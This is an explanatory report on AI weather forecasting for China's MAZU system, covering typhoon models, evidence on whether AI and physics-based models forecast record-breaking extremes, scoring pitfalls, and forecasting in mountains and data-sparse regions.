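It is unclear whether DaYu-TC or FuXi–SHTM is more accurate. At 72 hours, DaYu-TC's wind error was 16.6 m/s and FuXi–SHTM's was about 7.5 m/s, but the figures are not comparable. DaYu-TC's is a root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses, and the storms come from different years. The reference winds also differ. Hou and colleagues used American estimates of one-minute winds, which tend to be higher than the CMA's two-minute ones.

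The intensity of very strong typhoons is still hard to forecast. Three days ahead, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FengWu each underestimated Typhoon Bolaven's wind speed by more than 54 m/s. DaYu-TC's regional model reduced these errors to between 38 and 42 m/s, still more than the minimum wind speed of a typhoon.

### Niu's model in MAZU

According to 李, Niu's typhoon model joined a forecasting demonstration in 2025 as part of MAZU and ranked first overall among the Chinese and foreign methods. The article gives no scores. In 2026 the model predicted 108 hours ahead that Typhoon Bavi would make landfall near Yuhuan, in Zhejiang province. This forecast was unusually good, since FuXi–SHTM's average track error in 2024 stayed within 200 km up to that lead time, which is accurate for a typhoon but too large to pinpoint one town.

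Niu describes AI as the "navigator" that sets the general direction and the physics-based model as the "sculptor" of the storm's interior. This description fits FuXi–SHTM but not HITS, which has no physics-based model running alongside it. MAZU's typhoon model is therefore probably FuXi–SHTM or a successor with a different AI model, though neither 李 nor Sixth Tone names it. *直击WAIC｜3公里精细预报、6小时更新* (温 and 温, 2026) lists only Fenglei, Fengqing and Fengshun as MAZU's AI models.

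Sixth Tone reports that the model from Niu's team helps provide warnings for Djibouti's port. But Djibouti, at about 43°E, is more than 1,600 km west of the area that the published FuXi–SHTM covers, and HITS's area starts even further east, at 80°E. The group may have set up SHTM for a new area, which is possible with a physics-based model, or supplied something it has not published. The article could also be using "model" loosely to mean the whole warning system.

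### Yushi and the Djibouti terminal

Chinese reports on Djibouti name a different model, Yushi. In July 2026 the CMA handed over version 2.0 of the country's system, which adds a terminal with a built-in weather chip. 刘 and 陈 (2026) report in *妈祖（MAZU）”吉布提2.0版交付* that the chip holds nowcasting algorithms and "Yushi and other AI forecasting models", and works with a weather radar to warn of local extreme weather. The CMA expects the system to be in use by the end of 2026.

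Yushi, or "Rain Master", forecasts severe thunderstorms and similar weather. China Daily's *AI meteorological center inaugurated in Shanghai* (2025) says the Shanghai Meteorological Service developed it with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the NMC and the CMA's information centre. It does not list the Shanghai Typhoon Institute among the developers. 新民晚报's *有望将强对流预警提前45分钟* (2025) says Chen Shiqi, an engineer at the service, manages Yushi's development, and describes Yushi as a series of short-range warning models.

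The design has nothing to do with spectral nudging. Yushi takes three-dimensional radar data and estimates how fast air is rising, using the continuity equation, which expresses the conservation of mass. If the density of the air hardly changes, the equation is

∂*u*/∂*x* + ∂*v*/∂*y* + ∂*w*/∂*z* = 0,

where *u* and *v* are the horizontal winds and *w* is the vertical wind. Air that flows together near the ground has to go up. For example, if the horizontal terms add up to −0.001 per second throughout the lowest kilometre, the air at the top of that layer rises at 1 m/s. Strong rising motion feeds a thunderstorm, so this helps the model predict when a storm will form or die out.

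Xu Jianming, head of Shanghai's central meteorological observatory, told China Daily that Yushi was "expected" to provide warnings 15 to 45 minutes earlier. Meteorological Technology International's *China Meteorological Administration unveils two AI meteorological models* cites the CMA as saying Yushi had already done this, although the model was still in trial operation. Neither article describes a test, so the figure is best read as a target.

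Yushi probably reached Djibouti through its developers. The Shanghai Meteorological Service took on the Djibouti project, according to the Belt and Road Portal. Gong reports that the service built MAZU-Urban, the basis of Djibouti's first version, with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and others.

However, 刘 and 陈 also report that version 2.0 provides forecasts for three days ahead, updated every six hours, on a grid that has gone from 9 km to 3 km. Yushi is a short-range storm model and is unlikely to produce these, so another model presumably does. It could be Niu's FuXi–SHTM, which has run on both grids, but those sizes are common for regional models, so the match is weak evidence. It isn't clear from the reports which model makes Djibouti's three-day forecasts. Even if it is FuXi–SHTM, its published scores are for typhoons in the western Pacific, and only a comparison with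 wind measurements at the port would show how well it works there.

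## Whether AI models can forecast record-breaking extremes

The training data for a place contain no examples of a record-breaking extreme there. A physics-based model can still calculate one, because its equations apply at 45°C just as they do at 35°C. An AI weather model has learned only from examples, which is a reason to expect it to fail. Tests published in 2026 show that some AI models do fail, but the results depend on the kind of forecast, the variable and the scoring method.

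Pan Jinjun of the CMA pointed to a real shortage of extreme-weather samples. A flood with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year has only about a one-in-three chance of appearing at least once in 39 years of data. But Pan also said that AI models had already shown strong capabilities with typhoons and other hazardous weather, according to China Economic Net. He did not say that physics-based models do better.

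### The evidence that AI models fail

The most cited evidence comes from Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For every land grid cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, roughly the AI models' training period. They then searched 2020 for values beyond those limits and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

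One heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells and on several days, so these records are not separate events. They also include mild-sounding cases, such as an unusually warm January afternoon.

Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast (from Google DeepMind), Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution single forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model. Over all the weather of 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. On the records the order was reversed:

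- HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. Its lead was largest at short range and narrowed beyond five days.
- The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts for the records that did occur were too mild.
- Their errors grew almost in a straight line with the margin by which a record was broken. The errors of HRES grew much less.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. The results for 2018 were similar. The AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, so even when several of them forecast no record, that is only weak evidence that none will occur.

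Another way to test whether a model can go beyond its training data is to remove the extremes from those data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues at the University of Chicago did this with an AI weather model called FourCastNet. They trained five versions on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version's data contained no tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above (winds of at least about 50 m/s). Other versions' data excluded such storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The group then tested the versions on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5 (winds of at least about 70 m/s).

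The group's paper, *Can AI weather models predict out of distribution gray swan tropical cyclones* (2025), reports that all versions were about equally good at forecasting ordinary global weather. But the version trained without strong cyclones could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. Its training data included plenty of weaker cyclones, but it did not extrapolate from them to stronger ones. The versions trained without strong storms from a single ocean basin still had some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because they had learned from storms in other basins.

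This experiment is better evidence of a real limit than the comparison with HRES, because the model versions differ only in their training data. However, it covers one early model and one type of storm. The full training record includes many strong cyclones, so the gap between the training data and the storm being forecast is larger in this experiment than in most real forecasts.

### A local record may be familiar from elsewhere

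The storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 shows why learning from other regions matters. In ERA5, it dropped 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km wide around the city. The highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts of the storm from three AI models. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both forecast a peak above 50 mm, and GraphCast forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead. FuXi got the timing and place right, but its five-day forecast stayed below the training maximum.

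The local rainfall record clearly did not cap the forecasts from GraphCast and AIFS. The Chicago group favours "translocation" as the explanation, meaning that the models learned from similar storms elsewhere. The training data contained many storms of the same type, between 20 and 50 degrees north, that brought at least as much rain as the Dubai storm. Even around Dubai, the humidity and the northward wind each had precedents, but together they carried more moisture northwards than in any earlier storm there.

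The group found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms. It also reports that AI models do poorly even on events in the tail of the global distribution. ECMWF found that its physics-based model had also predicted the Dubai storm quite accurately, so that case does not show that AI models outperform conventional forecasting.

Most of the records that Zhang and colleagues counted were probably records for a particular place, not for the whole world. Britain, for example, first reached 40°C in July 2022, but the training data for a global model already included many 40-degree days from elsewhere. A storm or heatwave stronger than any previously recorded on Earth would be a much harder test, but such events are far too rare to produce a score.

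### Why a perfect average forecast misses records

Zhang and colleagues' main comparison measures errors only in cases where a record was broken. This puts a certain kind of forecast at a disadvantage, even if it is perfect.

Suppose a town's record high is 40°C and, given everything that can be known today, tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 39°C and a standard deviation of 1°C. The probability of breaking the record is then about 16 per cent. Training a model to minimise squared error teaches it to predict the mean, so its best possible forecast is 39°C.

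If the record *r* does fall, the average temperature is higher than 39°C, because only the hot outcomes count:

E[*Y* | *Y* > *r*] = *μ* + *σ* × *φ*(*z*) / (1 − *Φ*(*z*)), with *z* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*.

Here *μ* is the mean, *σ* is the standard deviation, *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and *Φ* is the share of the curve below *z*. The result here is 39 + 0.242 / 0.159, or about 40.5°C. The forecast of 39°C is therefore 1.5 degrees too low on average in these cases, even though it is the best possible forecast. On the other 84 per cent of occasions it is about 0.3 degrees too warm, so the errors cancel out overall.

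The apparent failure gets worse as the evaluation narrows to more extreme days.

| Days included | Probability | Average temperature on those days | Average error of the 39°C forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40°C | 16% | 40.5°C | 1.5°C too low |
| Above 41°C | 2.3% | 41.4°C | 2.4°C too low |
| Above 42°C | 0.13% | 42.3°C | 3.3°C too low |

The error rises almost in a straight line, as it did for the AI models in 2020, even though the forecast has no cap. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that, for any given forecast situation, a perfect forecast of the average is too low on days selected for being extreme, and that raising the threshold for "extreme" can never reduce that error. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that AI models cannot extrapolate.

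Scoring forecasts only on record days also rewards exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who always says 40.5°C in this situation would have an average error of zero on record days. That forecaster would also predict a record every time and be wrong five times out of six, but the score would leave out those false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues took precautions against this problem. They checked how the models traded false alarms against misses, and they also compared GraphCast and HRES on cases where both had predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES performed better in both tests.

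The selection effect also cannot explain the whole gap between the two kinds of model. If HRES forecasts were random draws from the town's distribution, they would also average 39°C on the record days and look no better than the AI model's. To do better, they must either contain extra information about those days or be biased towards extremes.

### Misses and false alarms

Zhongwei Zhang, that study's first author, has since helped to investigate which it is. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora on the records set in 2022. All four models started from ECMWF's analyses and were scored against those same analyses. The table shows some of the results, with lead times from one to ten days combined.

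| Record and model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat, GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Heat, Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Wind, HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind, GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Wind, Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

HRES leaned towards extremes for heat, predicting 50% more records than occurred, which helps on a score that ignores false alarms. It predicted about the right number of wind and cold records. Its smaller errors in both cases suggest that the AI forecasts fell short of a perfect average, though using ECMWF's own analyses as the reference probably helps HRES a little.

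Which model performed best depended on the score. HRES was generally best on record days alone, but it was clearly the worst at longer lead times on a version of squared error that also counts false alarms. That score is not neutral either, since it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues measured how much information the forecasts contained separately from how well their values matched reality. They found roughly the same amount of information in all of the forecasts, with slightly less in Pangu-Weather's.

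The table still gives weather services reason for caution. A service that expected a record only when a single AI forecast showed one would miss about seven in ten heat records and nine in ten wind records. With HRES it would catch more of them, but about two-thirds of its heat alarms would be false. Whether that is better depends on the consequences of missed records and false alarms.

### Scores that include every day

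A fairer test scores probabilities, and scores them on every day, including those when nothing happened. The usual tool is the threshold-weighted CRPS. It works like the ordinary CRPS, except that it first raises every value below the threshold *t* to the threshold itself. Differences between ordinary temperatures then disappear, and only the extreme part of the forecast counts:

twCRPS = average of |*v*(*x*) − *v*(*y*)| − ½ × average of |*v*(*x*) − *v*(*x*′)|, where *v*(*x*) = max(*x*, *t*).

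As before, *x* and *x*′ are forecasts from the ensemble, *y* is the outcome, and a lower score is better. For example, suppose the record is again 40°C, and tomorrow's temperature has a 16 per cent chance of being 41°C and will otherwise be 38°C.

| Ensemble forecast | Score if it reaches 41°C | Score if it reaches 38°C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members at 39°C | 1.00 | 0 | 0.16 |
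| 16% of members at 41°C, the rest at 39°C | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Half at 41°C, half at 39°C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All members at 41°C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The forecast that always shows 41°C looks perfect if only record days are counted, but the ensemble has a better average score over all days because it gives the record its true probability. That score is the same whether the ensemble's ordinary members show 39°C or 30°C, so researchers report it together with a score for the whole forecast.

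Such scores need probabilities, so single forecasts have to be converted first. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same conversion for HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, based on what happened after similar forecasts. If a model's forecasts of 38°C for a town were followed by 40°C or more in one case out of five, a new forecast of 38°C would mean a 20 per cent chance of reaching 40°C. This method doesn't penalise a model for always being too mild, as long as its higher forecasts go with higher outcomes.

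GraphCast then beat HRES on the monthly records of 2020 for every variable, type of record and lead time in the test. FuXi also did well. This suggests that the AI forecasts contained signs of a coming record even when the predicted value fell short of it.

The result describes potential skill, because the method set the probabilities for the 2020 forecasts using the 2020 outcomes, which a forecaster would not yet know. The researchers also ran a realistic test of Pangu-Weather and HRES, with probabilities based on 2018 and 2019. The ranking largely held for the most extreme 1 per cent of values, but the realistic scores generally fell further behind the potential ones as the events became more extreme. The shortage of samples that Pan described also affects calibration, because past forecasts include few examples of record-breaking events.

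### AI ensembles and heat records

Zhang and colleagues suspected that AI ensembles would have the same trouble as single AI forecasts, because both kinds of model are trained on ERA5. Physics World reports that the team has begun to test this. By October 2026, two other groups had published results, both finding that AI ensembles outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two Google models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (a version of GenCast), on temperatures over land in 2022. For heat records forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21 per cent better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts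 as 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it wasn't.

Between 39 and 45 per cent of the heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for WeatherGen. The physics-based ensemble's forecasts of the July 2022 heatwave in London got worse as the day approached. At 36 and 12 hours ahead, all of its members were cooler than the temperature London reached, while the AI models still gave that temperature a substantial probability.

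Part of this weakness is easy to fix. Physics-based ensembles tend to have too little spread near the ground, and many weather services correct them statistically. After a simple correction based on forecasts from 2018 and 2019, only 9 to 16 per cent of the records exceeded every member's forecast, which is as good as the AI models. The corrected ensemble still had a worse Brier score than either AI model, partly because it now predicted too many records.

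Those figures treat ECMWF's analyses as the truth, and WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen had extra training on such analyses. Wessel and colleagues therefore repeated the test with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. The AI advantage shrank but remained. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10 per cent better at 72 hours and 19 per cent better at 84 hours, and WeatherGen's was 7 and 16 per cent better. This is the strongest evidence in favour of AI on record heat, because neither model had trained directly on the station data. However, the analyses draw on station readings, so the two references are not fully independent.

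### Where the AI advantage shrinks

Van Velthoven and colleagues scored their four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind records. Measured against ERA5, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted scores two days ahead were 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's for heat and 34 to 41 per cent better for cold. At ten days, the gains fell to 2 to 10 per cent for heat and 9 to 17 per cent for cold.

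The AI models were weakest at forecasting wind. Two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles were 16 to 19 per cent better than the physics-based one, but the fourth, a reduced version of GenCast, was 29 per cent worse. The AI models' advantage also shrank for winds far above the old record. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested this by raising the threshold above the record by up to two standard deviations, calculated for each place and calendar month from how much the month's strongest wind varies from year to year. At the highest threshold and ten days ahead, the AI models WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were each about 5 per cent worse than the physics-based ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen outperformed that ensemble at every threshold and lead time.

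*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split for tropical cyclones. AI ensembles predict their tracks better than ECMWF's do, but still underestimate their peak winds.

For heat, the advantage seemed to grow with the margin, reaching between 55 and 62 per cent at the highest threshold two days ahead. This result does not rule out a soft cap. Only 28 cases in 2022 passed that threshold, and many may belong to the same few heatwaves. Most of the gain came from days when no such record was set, because the physics-based ensemble predicted these extreme records about eight times as often as they occurred. In the 28 cases when one was set, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18 per cent worse than the physics-based ones.

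Avoiding false alarms is an important forecasting skill, because the public will stop trusting a weather service that keeps predicting unprecedented heat. But those 28 cases are the only evidence of whether AI can forecast a country's worst heatwave, and physics-based models did slightly better on them.

Cold is more encouraging. Two days ahead, all four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based one on the 203 deepest cold records themselves.

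### How the reference data can reverse a ranking

Thermometers don't cover every grid cell, so most of these studies treat a gridded dataset as the truth. They usually choose ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analyses, which often disagree about extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 for 2022. ECMWF's analyses showed a record in only about half of those cases, and in about 480,000 others where ERA5 did not. The operational analyses have finer detail, especially over mountains, and come from a newer version of the model.

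Van Velthoven and colleagues showed how this can affect a comparison. They took two-day forecasts for 2020, selected the cases that were records in ERA5, and measured the errors of those same forecasts against each dataset.

| Type of record | Error against ERA5, HRES / GraphCast | Error against ECMWF's analyses, HRES / GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2.27 / 1.42°C | 0.87 / 1.40°C |
| Cold | 2.51 / 2.00°C | 1.25 / 1.69°C |
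| Wind | 1.35 / 1.59 m/s | 1.16 / 1.51 m/s |

For heat and cold, GraphCast had a smaller error than HRES when both were scored against ERA5, the data GraphCast learned to reproduce. HRES did better when they were scored against ECMWF's analyses, which it starts from. Pangu-Weather and FuXi showed the same reversal. For wind, HRES had the smaller error on both datasets.

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues judged each model against its own reference dataset, which was ERA5 for the AI models and ECMWF's analyses for HRES. HRES still performed better when they judged all the models against ECMWF's analyses. For temperature, that result is expected given the table and doesn't show that HRES was closer to the real weather, but their result for wind is more robust.

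The ensemble studies have the same weakness. Wessel and colleagues' AI models lost much of their lead when ERA5 was the reference, and their three-day forecasts of heat records had a worse Brier score than the physics-based ensemble's. Three of the four ensembles in Van Velthoven and colleagues' study generally fell behind on heat records when the reference changed from ERA5 to ECMWF's analyses. The choice of reference may also explain why one group found that the physics-based ensemble predicted too few heat records in 2022, while the other found that it predicted far too many of the most extreme ones.

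Weather station data are the obvious alternative. So far, only the test by Wessel and colleagues uses them to assess forecasts of record-breaking extremes, and it covers one year and one variable.

### Rain, floods and MAZU's own models

MAZU's users mostly ask for warnings of heavy rain, floods and storms, which the studies of record-breaking extremes barely cover. Zhang and colleagues left out rain because ERA5's rainfall data are unreliable in some regions. Wessel and colleagues studied only temperature, and Van Velthoven and colleagues studied temperature and wind.

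The exception is the study by Biegert, Allen and colleagues, which includes 14,417 cases of record 24-hour rainfall. GraphCast had the best potential skill and was clearly ahead of HRES at short lead times. But the grid cells were 1.5 degrees wide, or about 165 km at the equator, and the reference was again ERA5. Averaging over such a large area almost erases a cloudburst confined to one valley. Together with the Dubai storm, these results are a hopeful sign for forecasting widespread rain several days ahead. None of the studies tests forecasts of floods, which also depend on rivers, soil and drains.

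These studies also do not test any of the models that the CMA has built for MAZU, and the evidence on Pangu-Weather and FuXi may not apply to Fengqing. Fengqing does resemble the models that did badly in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, in that its published results are for single forecasts and it understates typhoon winds. Nobody has shown that its energy penalty helps with extremes, and few of the rainstorms used to calculate its good threat score will have broken a record.

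The CMA could quite easily repeat the record test for the countries that use MAZU and check the results against their weather stations. This matters because results vary by region. Wessel and colleagues found the largest AI gains for heat records in Asia and some of the smallest in Africa.

MAZU's physics-based forecasts are just as untested, because every comparison here uses ECMWF's model, which many meteorologists consider the best in the world. Even if ECMWF's model predicts a record that GraphCast misses, CMA-GFS may miss it too.

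### Which version of the claim holds

In the body of its article, Sixth Tone makes the narrower claim that AI models "can be less accurate" than conventional ones on record-breaking extremes. This is correct, and the evidence is strongest for single AI forecasts taken at face value, especially forecasts of record winds and the strongest cyclones. The claim would be wrong about AI models in general, because the best AI ensembles now forecast record heat, and probably record cold, better than ECMWF's ensemble does.

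The article's explanation, that there is little historical data for such events, is only partly right. The cyclone experiment supports it, but single AI forecasts would understate records even with unlimited data, because the models are trained to predict an average.

The broader claim below the headline, that the technology "still struggles", is also true, but equally so of conventional forecasting. In the comparison with weather stations, about half of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, and more than 60 per cent were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble.

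The narrower claim probably applies to MAZU's Fengqing model, though no one has tested this. Forecasters should therefore not rule out a new record when Fengqing predicts a value just short of the old one. An ensemble from any source would give a better idea of the risk.

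## Forecasting in mountains and where measurements are few

Fengqing uses a single height for each 25 km grid cell. This matters little on a plain, but in the Himalaya the ground within one cell can rise by thousands of metres. Several countries that use MAZU, including Pakistan and Ethiopia, have high mountains. Where weather stations are also scarce, forecasters lack the data to correct the forecast.

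### One height for a whole cell

At the average cooling rate of 6.5°C per kilometre, a valley station 1,000 m below the height the model uses for its cell will tend to be about 6.5°C warmer than forecast. The usual correction is

*T*(station) = *T*(model) + 6.5 × (*z*(model) − *z*(station)),

where *z* is height in kilometres.

AI models have this problem too. *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (2026) compares two runs of an AI model for the United States that started from different data. The average difference between the runs in temperature near the ground closely followed the difference in terrain height between the two data sources.

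The correction can also make a forecast worse. On calm, clear nights, cold air drains into valleys and can leave them colder than the air above, which is called an inversion. If the valley is 3°C colder than the air 1,000 m higher, adding 6.5°C makes the forecast 9.5°C too warm. ERA5, the usual training data, misses inversions in the Alps. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) puts ERA5's typical temperature error in Alpine valleys at more than 3°C and reports that ERA5 underestimates wind speeds.

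Rain depends on the slope of the ground. When wind blows towards a mountain, the air has to rise, which cools it and condenses its moisture. The upward speed near the ground is roughly

*w* = *u* × slope,

where *u* is the wind speed towards the mountain. A 10 m/s wind meeting a slope that rises 1,000 m in 5 km produces an updraught of 2 m/s. If the model's terrain spreads the same rise over 25 km, the updraught is only 0.4 m/s, so the model will probably produce too little rain on the windward side. Even a perfect average would hide the danger. If half the cell gets 100 mm and the sheltered half gets 20 mm, the cell's value is 60 mm.

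Wind speeds up where a valley narrows. If the valley's width halves and the depth of the moving air stays the same, the wind speed doubles. A model cannot reproduce this if its terrain leaves out the valley. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) notes that few studies have checked AI forecasts against weather stations in such terrain, where mountains and fjords too small for the models to represent strongly affect local wind.

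### Where stations and radars are scarce

With fewer measurements, the starting state is less accurate. In the thermometer example from the first section, the earlier forecast had a typical error of 2 degrees and the thermometer had one of 1 degree. Combining them reduces the typical error to 1 / √(1/2² + 1/1²), or about 0.9 degrees, while without the thermometer it stays at 2 degrees.

A lack of measurements also makes the training data less accurate. ERA5 uses no rainfall measurements from India (Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri, 2025, in *MAUSAM*). Around the start of the monsoon, it shows too little rain in the north-west and too much in the south-east compared with Indian rain gauges, according to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*. Models trained on ERA5's rainfall data can learn the same biases.

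Finally, the accuracy of the forecasts is hard to check. India has rainfall records back to 1901, which is unusual for a tropical country. Yet its most consistent national dataset uses 1,380 gauges, or about one for every four cells of a 25 km grid. In the more detailed version of the dataset, changes in which stations reported created false trends and a jump in extreme rainfall in the mid-1970s.

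### MAUSAM's test of seven AI models

Gupta and colleagues tested forecasts over India from seven AI models against measurements from 458 weather stations, India's rain gauges and the INSAT-3DS satellite. The models were FourCastNet, its successor FourCastNet-SFNO, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, GenCast, Aurora and AIFS.

Errors in near-ground temperature and wind for 2022 were 15 to 45 per cent larger against the stations than against ERA5. A model with an average error of 1.5 degrees against ERA5 would therefore have an average error of about 1.7 to 2.2 degrees at the stations. By 15 days ahead, the errors differed by a factor of about two. AIFS was the most consistent model overall.

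Part of the gap exists because a thermometer measures one spot, while a forecast gives an average for a whole grid cell. Even a perfect forecast of that average would differ from the station's reading. But people live at particular spots, so the larger figure is closer to what they experience.

The rain test covered only GraphCast, GenCast and AIFS. Their day-ahead forecasts predicted India's total daily rainfall well, but with too much light rain and too few days above 50 mm. All three missed extreme rain in Kerala at the end of July. GraphCast underestimated heavy rain the most, even though its day-ahead forecasts had the smallest average errors in 2024 in all four regions examined. Gauges tend to miss some rain because of wind and splashing, so the models may have underestimated heavy rain by more than the test showed.

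Forecasting at six-hour intervals also caused errors, because the usual forecast times are 11.30 a.m. and 5.30 p.m. in India and the hottest part of the afternoon falls between them. During the May 2022 heatwave, AIFS underpredicted Delhi's maximum temperature by 5 degrees. Gupta and colleagues did not test Fengqing, but it has the same grid spacing and time step as most of these models, so it probably makes similar errors with afternoon heat.

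AIFS was the only model that predicted cloud cover. Its errors for low cloud grew with lead time over the Himalaya and its foothills, among other places. The reference for low cloud was ERA5, because the satellite detects only the tops of clouds. This result is therefore less certain than those based on station measurements.

### Judging monsoon forecasts by farmers' decisions

Farmers who rely on rain need to know when to plant, because seedlings may die if a long dry spell follows the first showers. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, by Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, therefore judged six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model on whether they predicted the start of the local rainy season.

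The group started from an existing definition designed for farming. Under it, the rainy season begins with the first five-day wet spell that brings at least as much rain as a typical wet spell in that place, provided no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. Applying the dry-spell condition five days before the rains would require a 35-day forecast, so the group replaced it with a rule based on the usual date when the monsoon reaches Kerala, in India's far south.

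The baseline was the average start date from past years, which many farmers already know. The group measured the average error in days, how often a model missed the start, and how often it predicted the start much too early. It ran forecasts from fixed dates every year, which can reveal false alarms that tests begun a few days before a known event can't.

For 2019 to 2024, nearly all the models beat the baseline up to about 15 days ahead. In central India, their average error was about two days smaller than the baseline's, with a similar rate of false alarms. Some had skill up to about three weeks ahead. Six years provide only six monsoon starts per place, so the group also ran the open AI models for 1965 to 1978, before their training data begin. No model was best on every measure, and the ensembles were generally overconfident.

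FuXi had a competitive average error, but in some years it predicted no start to the monsoon at all, as did FuXi-S2S, whose design Fengshun follows. India's agriculture ministry instead combined AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM with historical rainfall statistics to send forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 2025. Both models predicted the monsoon's unusual pause that year, which lasted almost three weeks after an early start in the south.

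This is good evidence that AI can help where conventional long-range forecasts have been poor, but it does not show that harvests improved. The test also used grid cells spanning 4 degrees, or about 440 km from north to south, which is too coarse to show whether the models can forecast differences between neighbouring valleys.

### Methods of local adaptation

The cheapest method is to correct systematic errors. Besides subtracting a fixed amount, forecasters can fit a line to past forecasts and a station's readings:

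corrected forecast = *a* + *b* × original forecast.

Estimating a forecast's average error at a station requires a record of measurements there, and it works best for ordinary weather. If errors vary by 3 degrees from day to day, the average error can be estimated to within about 0.3 degrees from 100 independent days, but only to within 1.5 degrees from four extremely hot days.

A neural network can learn corrections that depend on the terrain and the weather pattern. *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction* (2025) gives an example for mountains, using an 84-hour forecast on a 40 km grid. The typical error was 2.9 degrees after a simple height correction, and the network reduced it to 1.4. This is a single case, but it suggests that much of the error left after the height correction was predictable.

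Downscaling converts a coarse forecast to a finer grid, using either a regional physics-based model or a neural network. *From Global to Local* (2026) describes a network for the United States that was more accurate than Aurora when checked against weather station data, especially in mountains and near coasts. But a network needs detailed records to learn local patterns of rain and wind, and most of MAZU's users have far fewer such records than the United States.

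Retraining, or fine-tuning, continues a global model's training on local data. It can change how the weather develops in the forecast, whereas a correction only adjusts the finished forecast. With few stations, the model may memorise their peculiarities, so a fair test needs both stations and years that were not in the training data.

Local radar helps mainly with the first few hours. It measures the strength of the echo from raindrops, *Z*, which software converts to a rain rate *R* in millimetres per hour. A common formula is

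*Z* = 200 × *R*^1.6.

If a radar measures the echo as 3 decibels too strong, it overestimates the rain by about 54 per cent. A radar therefore needs nearby rain gauges to check its estimates, and in mountains it also needs a clear view of the valleys.

MAZU reportedly uses at least some of these methods. Pakistan's version takes in local radar data. It is also calibrated to the country's own data, according to Pakistan's acting weather chief, Zaheer Ahmed Babar, in Geo News' *Can a Chinese AI weather system help Pakistan manage the impacts* (2026). "Calibrated" could mean anything from subtracting an average error to retraining a model. Djibouti's move from a 9 km to a 3 km grid suggests downscaling, though the reports don't explain how it is done. None of these reports mentions retraining Fengqing on a user's data.

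Niu's sequence of better datasets, then independent evaluation, then local adjustment is sensible, because the evaluation needs good data to be reliable and is itself needed to show whether the adjustments help. Niu gives no results, however, and experts interviewed for Geo News' article think it is too early to judge MAZU's accuracy in Pakistan's terrain.

### Floods from glacial lakes

Even a perfect weather forecast would not predict every mountain flood. In a glacial lake outburst flood, water suddenly escapes from a lake dammed by ice or by moraine, the loose rock that glaciers leave behind. In October 2023, frozen moraine fell into South Lhonak Lake in the Indian state of Sikkim. About 50 million cubic metres of water escaped, killing at least 55 people and destroying a large hydropower dam, according to *Which Site, and When* (2026).

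Weather can contribute. Heat and monsoon rain melt ice, raise lakes and weaken their dams. The water's push on each metre of a dam's length is

*F* = ½*ρgh*²,

where *ρ* is the density of water, *g* is gravity and *h* is the water's depth at the dam. A rise from 20 to 22 m therefore increases the push by 21 per cent. But a dam usually fails when something specific overwhelms it, such as a landslide that sends a wave over the top. *Which Site, and When* cites two inventories in which Himalayan moraine-dam floods did not become more frequent even as the lakes grew.

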